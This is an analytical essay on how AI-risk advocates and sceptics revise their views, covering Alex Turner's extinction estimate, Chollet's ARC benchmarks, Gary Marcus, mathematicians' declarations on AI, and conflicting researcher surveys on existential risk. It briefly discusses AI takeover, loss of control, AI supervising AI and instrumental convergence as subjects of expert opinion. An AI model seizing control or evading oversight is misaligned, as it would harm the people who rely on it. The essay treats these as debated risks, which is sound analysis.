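On 23 October 2026, at a summit held by the Indian broadcaster NDTV, Alex Turner put the chance that AI will kill humanity within ten years at one in three. EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026), which draws on NDTV's recording, reports that he thought this could happen without anyone telling an AI to do it, and added, "It depends on what we do next." He said researchers may struggle to anticipate what emerges from very large training runs, or to keep the resulting systems aligned with human intentions. He wanted leading companies to slow their largest runs while smaller laboratories and businesses carried on. Jagran's Hindi news report *AI could wipe out humans in the next 10 years* (2026) adds that he also worried about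 competition between companies and the use of AI to supervise AI.

The figure is less firm than the headlines suggested. Turner called it an intuitive judgement based on his experience in AI safety, not on a formal model. He had also written "roughly one in three" in the *Guardian* that September, but he was referring to an AI takeover, which people might survive, and that passage gave no ten-year limit. Jagran's report changed one in three to 33 per cent, which looks more precise. *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (Spencer, 2026), a tabloid report, paired the warning with Donald Trump's praise for AI.

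The essay and the estimate are consistent, because a person can reject several arguments for a conclusion and still believe it for other reasons. The kind of system that Turner set aside in 2024 is now common, and EconoTimes reports that he spoke in October about increasingly autonomous systems. This development may have changed his view, but this is a guess, since the reported remarks do not mention the arguments he rejected. Other researchers could check his objection to the theorem line by line, but they have no comparable way to check an intuition, so it is hard to say what evidence would lower his estimate.

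Turner resigned from Google DeepMind before he gave the estimate, but he did so because a military contract did not restrict autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, not because of extinction risk. *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* describes a campaign that began over Google's sales of cloud services to the US Department of Homeland Security and grew into an effort to stop the contract. Turner therefore made his biggest public sacrifice for concerns that people usually associate with the other side, the AI ethics camp.

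Turner attacked the contract on X in the spring, while he still worked for Google, writing, "I spent the last 2 months trying to prevent this" (Fortune, 2026). Since he was willing to do that, he would probably have given his estimate too, if he had held it then. Still, leaving may have made it easier for him to speak, as with Hinton.

Turner also benefited from resigning. Readers of *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) on LessWrong, a forum where much of the safety camp talks, called the essay timeless and valuable. One defended its harsh opinions of Google, arguing that Turner would otherwise have had to censor himself. His later estimate drew interest from newspapers on two continents. These rewards give no reason to doubt his sincerity, but he received them for resigning and for giving an alarming number. His real concession, the 2024 essay, had done nothing to make him a public figure.

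### What public updating rewards

People in the safety camp often talk of "updating", meaning changing a probability when evidence arrives, and they praise those who do it openly. The AI 2027 team planned to give out thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios, and now aims to revise its forecast dates every quarter. In the LessWrong comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one reader gave his own dates, then reconsidered and said he had described them inaccurately: "My views aren't that stable on reflection as is apparent here."

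The norm protects some dissent about core arguments too. In April 2024, in the thread *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, Barnett listed the views that made him more optimistic about AI than most effective altruists and less keen on heavy regulation. He said he spent a significant amount of time pushing back against arguments about AI risk. Readers gave the post a score of 134, which suggests that the community does not punish every unwelcome opinion.

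Even so, the people who built a core argument seem slower to revise it than forecasters are to revise a date, though Turner is the exception among those discussed here. A forecaster can easily move a median from 2029 to 2028, having given both years a fair chance all along, and can move it back next quarter. The word "update" also lets someone change position without saying "I was wrong". It is harder to revise an argument by small degrees. Someone who withdraws one also takes away the reason colleagues gave for choosing their careers, and cannot easily restore it later.

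The difference could have an innocent explanation. METR publishes new measurements relevant to dates every few months, but there is almost no observable evidence about what goals a superhuman machine would have. Honest researchers would therefore revise their dates often and their core arguments rarely. The dispute over human values fits this explanation poorly, because GPT-4 did provide evidence about part of a core argument, and Bensinger and Soares conceded very little. But that is only one dispute, and both sides argued it badly.

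A researcher could make such concessions easier by writing down in advance what would count against a core argument, as AI 2027 did for the pace of progress. This method works less well for the part of the scenario that frightens people most. In episode 50 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland recalled that he and his co-authors had given the AI's particular goal in their story a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent, since any exact goal is unlikely. They will therefore have nothing to retract if an AI turns out to have a different goal.

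Turner has asked for more than this from his own opponents. Some of Google's leaders had pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons and stayed at the company after the Pentagon contract. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, written as turntrout, he said they could honestly explain themselves, renounce the pledge, or quit, but could not honestly stay silent.

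## What sceptics of AI's abilities and dangers have conceded

Since late 2024, new AI results have given capability sceptics far more occasions to admit a mistake than the AI safety camp. The sceptics' allies would least like to hear them concede that language models can solve unfamiliar problems, or that the people who build the models are sincere when they talk about extinction.

### François Chollet and the ARC tests

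In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published a set of puzzles called ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. Most people find this easy. Chollet expected systems that depend on patterns from their training data to do badly, because every puzzle has its own rule.

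He also thought the industry had taken a wrong turn towards language models. In 2024 he said that OpenAI had "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" (quoted in Afifi-Sabet, 2026). Chollet's organisation, ARC Prize, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The organisation began in June 2024 as a $1 million contest, which ARC Prize (2024) called an experiment to test whether AGI needs new ideas.

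Most of the scores since then come from ARC Prize itself, and the latest are from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Contest entries must run cheaply and offline, so their scores can't be compared directly with those of the companies' models.

| Date | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 55.5% for the best contest entry; 75.7% for OpenAI's o3, or 87.5% with far more computing |
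| May 2025 | ARC-AGI-2, launched in March | 3% for o3 |
| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 24% for the best contest entry |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, just launched | Under 1% for every leading model |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% or 99.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, depending on the set-up |
| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | 70.3% or 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra, depending on the set-up |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% for the best contest entry |

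Chollet made a partial concession in December 2024, when o3 did very well on his benchmark. He called the result a surprising and important advance, but said in the same announcement that o3 was not AGI and might score below 30 per cent on the next version, which he was preparing. o3 later scored far below 30 per cent on that version.

According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, Chollet saw the successes of o3 and later systems as evidence that the industry had changed its strategy. Newer models adapt to each problem as they work on it, rather than relying on what they learned in training, as older ones did. Chollet had long recommended something like this, so his reading is fair. But OpenAI, which he had accused of delaying progress, had made the advance, and had built it on a language model. He could still reply that the field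 would have got there sooner without OpenAI, a claim that test scores can't confirm or refute.

The main prize in the 2025 contest went unclaimed (ARC Prize, 2025). ARC Prize wrote on its website that AGI "remains unsolved" and that new ideas were "still needed". In their technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), Chollet, Knoop and colleagues identified the year's main development as the refinement loop, in which a system repeatedly improves its answer to a single puzzle. This shows a weakness in the original experiment, because nobody had specified how new an idea must be. Whichever technique beats a test can be counted afterwards as the new idea that was needed, so it is hard to imagine a result that would have led ARC Prize to announce that no new ideas were necessary.

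ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small games that come without instructions, so players have to discover both the goal and the rules. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* summarised the choice Chollet offered his critics at the launch. Either AGI is possible, in which case a true AGI will eventually solve the games because ordinary people can, or AI is only an automation tool that will need human help with every new task. The first option implies that a system that fails the games is not AGI, but it doesn't commit Chollet to accepting that a system that solves them is.

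In July ARC Prize (2026) still described the games as hard for AI. In August OpenAI used settings that ARC Prize had not turned on and reported a higher score for its model GPT-5.6 Sol than ARC Prize had measured. Chollet replied that software designed for the test was not allowed, but general settings available to every customer were acceptable. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* took this as an admission that the official score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

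That admission soon mattered, because on 3 September ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave the new model two scores. With the standard software, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and it scored 62.7 per cent. With a "provider adapter", which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves, it scored 99.9 per cent. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. The title of *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits the software. But human players can remember their reasoning between moves, so the higher score is not obviously the unfair one. Even the lower score was far above any model's score in March.

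Chollet's organisation, ARC Prize, published the near-perfect score itself on the day Astra came out. A reader commenting on a blog post about Astra by the sceptic Gary Marcus complained that ARC Prize had again been there "to pat OpenAI on the back". One complaint is a very mild penalty, but it comes from the side that Chollet's admissions disappoint.

Chollet's defence against the charge that he kept moving the criterion rests on a rule he stated in December 2024, before either of the later tests was public. He wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Under this rule, a new version of the test is just the next measurement against the same criterion. ARC Prize takes the same view, and describes the series as a way to measure the "residual gap" between AI and AGI. The rule also puts the other side of the argument at a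 disadvantage, because a good puzzle designer can postpone the arrival of AGI for as long as they keep thinking of new tasks.

How quickly AI beats the tests is more informative than the dispute over whether Chollet was entitled to replace them. The first version lasted about five years. The third appeared on 25 March 2026 and lasted a little over five months, according to the dates on ARC Prize's blog. ARC Prize plans a fourth for early 2027, and Faisal reports that it will test whether AI can create new ideas. If untrained people cannot pass it, Chollet will have abandoned his own rule, and the charge that he moved the criterion will be correct.

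### Gary Marcus on sincere fears

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, is probably the best-known critic of language models. On 10 September 2026, he replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* to a widely read thread by Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic. Coxon had written that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone.

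Marcus granted that there was good reason to think at least some companies really believe this. He defended Coxon against false stories about his career, agreed that the companies were guilty of hubris, and accepted that machines will presumably become superintelligent eventually. He denied that machines are trying to take over or will try any time soon. He also said he had never seen anyone explain carefully how a superintelligence that wanted to kill every last person would do it.

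He was much harsher about the rival camp, writing that "Doomers" are brilliant at publicity and fundraising but have little idea how to change anything, and that none of the safety work they funded has solved the core problem. In his view, their main achievement in the past decade has been to make the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors "toss in billions more" whenever someone says that AI will kill us all.

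Marcus made a real concession when he granted that the fear is sincere, because many critics of the industry treat talk of extinction as advertising. In *Things I Read About AI in 2026*, Salvaggio (2026) wrote that technology companies had "fueled their valuations and self-grandeur" with tales of a product that would destroy all life. Marcus's concession was partial. He accepts that the staff are afraid, but he keeps the part of this argument about money and holds that their fear does the same damage as a cynical campaign would.

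The claim about money is the weakest part of Marcus's post, because better products and paying customers could also explain the investment. He counted the 2023 pause letter among the Doomers' publicity successes, although he had signed it.

Marcus's view of extinction has changed little. In June 2023 he called the threat overblown, and Briefly's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* quotes him worrying that someone might use AI to provoke a nuclear war, before adding, "Extinction? I don't know." By 2026 he was calling such scenarios "absurd", but AI systems had become more capable, so the evidence hardly explains his firmer tone. He may have been reacting to the Doomers' growing audience.

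Gary Marcus is famous for writing in 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall". In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called Astra impressive and passed on reports that it was "a genuine advance". But he also found the result "extraordinarily vindicating", because Astra had solved the ARC games by building symbolic world models, which are explicit descriptions of how something works, written as compact rules. In one game, Astra recorded the level, the position of a hub and the lengths of several mechanisms in its own shorthand.

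Marcus has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbols of this kind as well as neural networks. Hendrix's *Humanity's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence* quotes an older passage in which Marcus wrote that "No single AI approach will ever be enough on its own". Whether Astra supports this position depends on how it works. If OpenAI built a separate symbolic component into it, Marcus was right about how to design such a system. If a neural network learned to write useful symbols through more training, he was right that symbols help but too pessimistic about what training could achieve. He complained in the same post that outsiders did not know how Astra worked, so he was claiming vindication without knowing which of these had happened, though he labelled the whole post "VERY tentative".

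Some of his other predictions are hard to score. GZERO Media's *Artificial intelligence how soon will we see meaningful progress* reports him saying that reliable answers in areas such as medicine would remain a distant prospect even with models like GPT-5. He gave no date or error rate. According to Futurism, he argued in 2026 that AI was not about to take anyone's job. That is also hard to score, because a company can cut staff and blame AI for a decision it would have made anyway.

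Two other well-known critics have revisited the phrase "stochastic parrots". Salvaggio writes that Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of *Stochastic Parrots*, said in 2026 that ChatGPT and Claude never were stochastic parrots and that most people misunderstand the term. This is a restatement, and the original paper gives it some support. *Stochastic Parrots* was about plain language models, and companies train chatbots much further before releasing them. But for five years many of the paper's admirers used the phrase to dismiss chatbots, so admirers as well as opponents misread it. Mitchell's co-author Emily Bender has moved less. She now compares a chatbot's output to papier-mâché made from its training data.

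### The mathematicians

Mathematicians have a profession to protect, though they are not a camp in the dispute over AI risk. In 2026 AI began to do a large part of the profession's most celebrated work. In 2025, when AI systems did well on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reported that mathematicians were unimpressed. Terence Tao, one of the most admired living mathematicians, said that what AI could do depended on how it was tested. The article added that a research problem may take nine years, compared with nine hours for an Olympiad paper.

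The first collective response came in June 2026, when sixteen researchers published the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics. They had worked on it for eight months after a conference in Leiden, according to Fanatical Futurist's *Mathematicians raise the alarm of AI threats to profession as tech encroaches* (2026). It appeared two weeks after OpenAI announced that a model had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. The declaration advises mathematicians, institutions and governments, and asks companies to meet the standards of academic research, according to a University of Edinburgh summary. It also acknowledges that AI offers major opportunities. Some of the advice is mild, such as to stay informed and choose tools carefully, as Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* shows. More than 2,100 mathematicians had signed when Columbia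 News published *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*.

On 11 September, Tao (2026) posted a blunter statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, signed by twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. A week earlier, AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in the subject, as Howlett (2026) reported in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*. The signatories wrote that language models could now "solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics". They argued that solving problems is only a tool and a proxy for understanding, and that AI companies' race to solve famous problems was harming the subject.

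The medallists conceded everything the companies had claimed about AI's ability, but almost nothing about what that ability is worth. Their concession on ability went further than that of the computer scientist Grochow, who told Coda Story that language models were far from having solved mathematics, but that "you can't say it's all BS".

The medallists' argument that understanding matters is older than AI's successes in mathematics. In 1994 the mathematician William Thurston, himself a Fields medallist, wrote that mathematicians produce "human understanding", a passage that Collas (2026) quotes in a discussion of AI. Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, begins with a similar line from Thurston, that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding" and not theorems by themselves. The medallists also argued that a proof of a famous problem used to bring new methods, which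 other people then simplified and taught to students. They said this process may stop if companies announce proofs faster than anyone can digest them.

Yet a sincere, long-held view can still serve as boundary work. Mathematics, like Tyndall's science, can be truthfully described in two ways, as proving hard theorems or as seeking understanding. Its honours often go to the person who proves a hard theorem first, and several of the signatories won their medals largely for doing so. Pierre Deligne, for example, proved the last of the Weil conjectures, and Maryna Viazovska solved the problem of packing spheres in eight dimensions. Their proofs also contained new ideas, so they can say that the medal rewarded understanding. But the medallists emphasised understanding when arguing against the companies, and that description leaves more room for humans.

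M. Levent Doğan, a mathematician and postdoctoral researcher in Munich, complained in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that universities and journals have rewarded output for decades. He thought it would be strange to build such institutions and then "blame machines for becoming extraordinarily efficient" at producing what they reward. He agreed with the medallists about understanding, and wanted them to use their authority to change how mathematicians judge one another.

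The other response is by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, one of the companies the medallists criticised. He also accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that its standards have always changed. Mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully absorbed, including a classification of certain algebraic structures whose proof covers thousands of pages. People could likewise study what machines produce and decide which parts deserve to be understood. His argument answers the worry about incomprehensible proofs better than the worry about students, who learn by working on problems that a machine may now solve first.

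Mathematicians can show which motive is stronger by what they do next. If departments start giving more credit for explanation and less for being first, in human work as well, the profession will have given something up to follow the medallists' principle. If they apply the principle only to machines, it will look much more like a way to keep machines out.

There is little sign that loyalty forced anyone to sign. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, published an essay within a week explaining why he had not signed. Tao is unlikely to have been hiding an old hostility to AI, since he had spent years encouraging colleagues to use it. More than 7,200 people had signed by 16 September, but adding one's name to a text by 25 of the most eminent people in one's field carries very little risk, so the number is almost no evidence of how many had privately accepted AI's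 abilities before.

### Scoring a commentator

Someone who suspects that sceptics never admit mistakes can check their past predictions. Dan Luu, a programmer and blogger, did this for Ed Zitron, a commentator (not a researcher) who has long argued that the AI boom is mostly hype. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu first discloses that he is invested in AI companies only through index funds and a few small investments, does not work for one, and once failed a telephone interview at an AI laboratory.

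Luu's worked example is a talk from November 2024 in which Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that the big technology firms were forcing AI into everything because they no longer knew how to grow. Luu compared this with the companies' accounts. Meta's revenue rose from $135 billion in 2023 to $201 billion in 2025, and in the first half of 2026 it was 30 per cent higher than a year before. Google's parent company and Microsoft also grew by more than 10 per cent in both 2024 and 2025. Luu traced the mistake to Zitron's reliance on an outside firm's estimates of how many people used Facebook, when Meta's own figures showed no lasting decline.

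Luu's method is useful because anyone can repeat it using the original words, the date, and a figure that neither side controls. It works well on Zitron's claim that these firms could not grow, but less well on the word "dying", because, as Luu admits, somebody could insist that Meta is still dying. He rejects this as contrary to the spirit of the claim. That is sensible, but a scorer who dislikes the speaker can also appeal to the spirit of a vague remark to mark it false.

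A scorer also decides which remarks count as predictions. Luu says he chose his example arbitrarily, but a single talk cannot establish an error rate, and a bad score means little without a comparison. In 2022 he found that the professional futurists he examined were mostly wrong too, and many of them were optimists about technology. He also notes that a person can be right for bad reasons or wrong for good ones. Zitron's claims about Meta concern business. A company can grow while its AI disappoints, or lose money on AI that works very well, so the score is weak evidence of whether sceptics have misjudged the technology.

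Zitron's incentives also differ from a scientist's. Luu thinks that readers cite Zitron because he is angry and has numbers, and that anger attracts an audience. A commentator who keeps conceding points may lose subscribers. Researchers face some of this pressure when they write newsletters, as Marcus does, but they also have colleagues who will remember a bad forecast.

### What each had promised

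Chollet committed himself in advance more than the other sceptics did. He built a public test with hidden questions, let his own organisation publish the results, and put a number on at least one forecast. However, he never named a score that would make him call a system AGI.

The medallists made no forecast and have not said what evidence would persuade them that AI was helping mathematics. Zitron made claims in his talk that others could check, but he had not agreed to have them checked. LeCun set a deadline of early 2027 for his forecast about language models but has not said who will judge it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who expect AI to spread slowly, have worked with opponents to identify observations that would distinguish their views.

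At the end of 2024, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI. They agreed on ten tasks, and Marcus will lose if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. Some, such as writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, depend heavily on taste. Others are more concrete, such as turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check, or learning the basics of almost any new video game within hours.

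In September 2026 Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage. Astra had just mastered a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, using fewer moves than most people need. Those games are small and abstract, while the bet covers almost any new game, so Marcus may be right that the task remains open. He and Brundage will have to decide how many commercial games a model must learn before the task counts as done, and they would do better to settle that before the next model arrives.

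## What researchers say anonymously, and what they think their colleagues believe

Few AI researchers have made a public bet, signed an open letter or changed sides in a newspaper interview. Surveys can reach those who haven't, and a promise of anonymity should weaken the pressure from any camp. But the results of two of the largest such surveys seem to conflict on how seriously the field takes existential risk.

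In June and July 2024, a team at University College London asked researchers around the world, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 per cent of those who answered named existential risk (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed 2,778 researchers and asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was about 5 per cent (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

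Capability sceptics can cite the UCL figure as proof that hardly anyone in the field worries about extinction, while safety advocates can cite the AI Impacts figure as proof that the typical researcher sees a 5% chance of catastrophe.

### How one person can give both answers

A researcher might put the chance that AI will ever cause extinction or something comparable at 5 per cent, and the chance that faked videos will disrupt an election in her country within five years at 70 per cent. If the UCL team asked what most worries her, she would honestly answer "fake videos". If AI Impacts asked her for the chance of extinction, she would just as honestly answer "5 per cent". A hundred colleagues with the same opinions would produce a UCL figure of zero and an AI Impacts median of 5 per cent.

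The UCL question counts only first choices, so a danger that every researcher ranked second would score zero. The AI Impacts question produces a probability but doesn't measure how much the respondent worries about the danger.

The real figures are compatible in much the same way. One in ten of the AI Impacts respondents put at least a 25 per cent chance on outcomes as bad as extinction. If a third of those people named existential risk as their greatest worry and nobody else did, the UCL figure would be 3.3 per cent, close to the actual figure of 3.4 per cent before rounding.

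AI Impacts also asked people to rate eleven possible problems. False information came top, with 86 per cent calling it a substantial or extreme concern. Disinformation also came top in the UCL survey, where O'Donovan and colleagues gave researchers a list of harms to tick. Both groups of respondents were fairly optimistic about AI overall. In the UCL survey, 87 per cent thought the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks. In the AI Impacts survey, 68 per cent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance.

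The UCL figure of 3.4 per cent for extinction also looks less striking beside the others in the same list. Malicious use, the most common worry, appeared in only 10.6 per cent of the 3,718 written answers, bias in 4.5 per cent, privacy in 4.0 and inequality in 3.8. If 3.4 per cent meant that researchers do not care about extinction, the similar figures for bias, privacy and inequality would mean that they barely care about the main subjects of the AI ethics camp.

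The figures also depend on how the team sorted the answers. They read them by hand and sorted them into 51 categories, allowing up to three for each answer. Existential risk was separate from "alignment and control" (4.0 per cent), "advanced AI" (2.0), unspecified "safety" (1.6) and "disempowerment" (1.0). Together these five categories make up 12 per cent, slightly more than malicious use, if no answer fell into more than one of them. That total overstates concern about catastrophe, since some of the answers had little to do with it. One person in the "advanced AI" category wrote only that AGI was the most interesting worry. But the team did combine four kinds of misuse and overuse to reach its figure of nearly 25 per cent for worries about how people use AI.

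Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledged part of this in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an article for the research network Responsible AI UK. She wrote that "the 3% figure doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future systems. She also said that subjective judgement had shaped the categories. But she still thought the result corrected media hype about extinction, and the article's full title includes the answer "Our survey suggests not". The survey question cannot support that answer, because it asked about people's single greatest worry.

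The AI Impacts median is just as easy to misread. Half the respondents gave 5 per cent or less, but the mean was 16.2 per cent because some gave very high figures. Five researchers who answered 0, 1, 5, 15 and 60 per cent would have the same median and mean. It would be true to say that the typical researcher in this group answered 5 per cent, although only one of the five did.

### Small changes of wording

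AI Impacts expected wording to affect the answers, so it randomly assigned respondents different versions of the extinction question. It also asked nearly all of them a broader question about the long-run effects of AI that can outperform people at every task.

| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
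| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route, yet its median estimate was twice as high. Each person saw only one of the three extinction questions, so no individual was inconsistent. Perhaps stating a cause makes extinction easier to imagine.

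Wording had a much larger effect on dates. One group of researchers gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The survey asked another group about occupations instead of tasks, and their date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain by any real difference between the two events. Grace and colleagues suspect the wording affected the answers, though they note that the occupation question also followed several questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver.

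They also cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Those who first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, gave estimates nearly a million times lower than the others did. If AI researchers react the same way, we can learn very little from the 5 per cent median.

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, doubts that researchers who put the risk at 5 per cent really think it is closer to one in a million. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she argues that someone who thinks the chance is one in a million, and feels obliged to give a whole number, would write 0 or 1 per cent, not 5. She also reports that researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of very capable machines gave similar or slightly higher figures than the others. If reflection greatly lowered the estimates, theirs should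 have been the lowest. Her first argument is strong, but the second is weaker because people who already worry about AI are more likely to spend time thinking about it.

O'Donovan and colleagues have a more basic objection, that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. AI Impacts did publish the full spread of answers, which varied widely. But a researcher who has never thought about extinction must still give a number when asked, and that number looks like a considered opinion.

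There is some evidence that these researchers were poor forecasters, at least about mathematics. In 2023 they thought AI would take 22 years to have an even chance of proving theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals. Less than three years later, the Fields medallists wrote that AI could solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics.

These effects limit what anyone can infer about hidden beliefs. If a researcher says "a few per cent" on television and writes 10 per cent in a survey, that difference isn't evidence of pressure, because answers to two versions of the AI Impacts question differed by at least as much.

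### Money and who replies

The UCL and AI Impacts teams have criticised each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues wrote that the AI Impacts survey was "framed in ways that undermine the value of its findings" and noted that the organisation behind it focuses on existential risk. Grace thought the UCL methods were worse than her own in most relevant ways.

O'Donovan and colleagues put the UCL survey's response rate at 7.6 per cent, while Grace puts it at 4. Both are right, but they count different responses. The team invited 99,516 people, of whom 7,595 started the survey (7.6 per cent) and 5,318 finished it (5.3 per cent). The team analysed 4,260 responses (4.3 per cent). Grace's figure of 15 per cent for her own AI Impacts survey counts everyone who entered an answer. Among people who reached the end, the rate was about 14 per cent for AI Impacts and 5.3 per cent for UCL. AI Impacts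 did better on either count, probably because it paid each respondent $50 and UCL paid nothing. In a pilot, AI Impacts had found that the payment raised the response rate substantially.

A low response rate biases a survey's results only if the people who reply have different opinions from those who don't. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an extreme example of how large that difference can be. People who had chosen to attend an event about existential risk at Harvard answered a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question before it began, and their median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent. They were not a sample of AI researchers, and they answered more than two years after the AI Impacts respondents, but their interest in the subject probably explains much of the difference between the two groups.

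Grace gives three reasons to think that worried people did not inflate her results in this way. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 95 per cent of people who answered any question finished the survey, so hardly anyone left on reaching the questions about extinction. And researchers who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines are unlikely to have filled in a long survey out of fear of AI, yet they also gave a median of 5 per cent.

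Some people also refused to take part because they disliked the project. In a later round, AI Impacts included a link that let people explain why they were not taking part. Only twelve did so, out of tens of thousands. Two of them said that, among other reasons, they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research, including campaigns to slow AI down and attention going to long-term risks instead of systemic problems. They withheld even anonymous answers partly because those answers might help a rival camp. This isn't quite coalition pressure, since nobody would have punished them for replying, but it affects the evidence in a similar way.

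A rough calculation suggests that such refusals did not create the 5 per cent median. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll in which refusals accounted for about a tenth of non-responses, though she thinks the true share is unlikely to be that high. Of every 100 people invited, 15 replied and 85 did not, so even at that rate only 8 or 9 would have refused deliberately. If all of them would have answered "zero", and everyone else resembles the people who replied, the true median would be the answer about 45 per cent of the way up the AI Impacts list instead of halfway up. According to Grace, that answer is also 5 per cent. The median would fall only if refusers were much more common, which a poll with twelve replies cannot rule out.

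The bias could also make researchers look less worried than they are. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that these surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. Grace found that researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates replied less often than others but gave higher estimates of extinction risk, so a more representative sample might have looked slightly more worried.

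Grace says she has little reason to please her funders because funding for this kind of work has been easy to find. This is not very reassuring, since it may be easy to find because the funders are worried about AI. Her better argument is that much of the money went to paying respondents, which reduces bias. AI Impacts also registered its analysis in advance and published its questions, so critics can check whether it chose the wording or the statistics to suit a sponsor.

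O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL call the 3 per cent figure "a corrective" to the AI safety camp's focus on speculative risks, and they recommend that policymakers concentrate on present concerns. They sampled authors who had posted AI papers to an online repository, including social scientists who study AI and scientists in other fields who use it. AI Impacts instead wrote to authors from six leading AI conferences and journals. Each definition of an AI researcher suits its team's argument fairly well, and neither is obviously the right one.

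Both teams have also reported points that were inconvenient for them. O'Donovan and colleagues expected researchers' opinions to be very different from the public's, but found that the two groups largely agreed about the most important harms. Grace says a serious weakness of her survey is that nobody knows how many respondents were thinking of literal extinction. She adds that, in her experience, AI researchers seem more concerned about other issues, which is close to what the UCL team has been saying.

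### Newer figures

AI Impacts ran another round in 2024. Grace wrote in 2025 that the results were "coming soon", and that notice was still on her page in mid-2026. The UCL results come from a single round. Both surveys therefore describe what researchers thought before the large advances of the past two years.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI, meaning the development of the most capable systems. In 2023, AI Impacts had asked what rate of progress would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 per cent chose a slower rate, 27 per cent the current one and 38 per cent a faster one. Many researchers may well have become more worried, but these two results are not enough to show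 a trend. The questions differ, the respondents may differ too, and wording affected answers even within the 2023 survey.

### Does ignorance of the arguments explain scepticism?

Some safety advocates think that other researchers are unconcerned about AI risk because they have never encountered the arguments. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) examined this idea by surveying 111 AI experts, two-thirds of them academics. Field had emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference.

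Field asked respondents how well they knew several AI safety terms. One was "instrumental convergence", the safety camp's name for Hinton's point that gaining control helps with almost any goal. About 63 per cent had never heard of the term or had heard only the name, and 21 per cent knew it fairly well or better. Another was "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the respondents who knew this term well, 15 per cent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

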